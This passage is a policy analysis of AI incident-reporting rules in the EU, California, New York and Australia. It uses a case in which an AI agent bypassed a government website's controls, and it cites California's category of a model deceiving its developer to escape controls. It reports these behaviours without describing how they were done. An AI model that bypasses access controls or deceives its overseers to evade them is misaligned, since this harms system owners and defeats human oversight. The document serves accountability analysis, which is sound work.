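How each law defines an incident determines how much it will reveal. In the EU, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's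 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's amended law is similar.

The Medicare breach would probably have fallen outside all of them, even if it had happened in Europe or California. It injured nobody and disrupted no essential service, and the controls the agent bypassed belonged to a government website. Drug regulators, by comparison, ask for reports of harms that are only suspected.

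If the breach had been reportable, New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. Both deadlines run from discovery, so neither covers the 54 days before OpenAI knew. A reporting duty alone may even discourage companies from searching their logs, since they only have to report what they find. Article 55 partly guards against this by requiring developers to keep track of serious incidents, and Article 72 will require suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after sale.

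Anyone, not only the developer, can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, the office must publish yearly summaries that combine the details and leave out the companies' names. Outsiders will learn how many reports arrived, but they won't be able to calculate a rate without usage figures.

Australia is considering a broader duty. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case, but did not publish the review's findings. Infobae reported that companies would have to disclose out-of-control models immediately. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia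 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date. A law in those terms would cover the Medicare breach without proof that it had harmed anyone.
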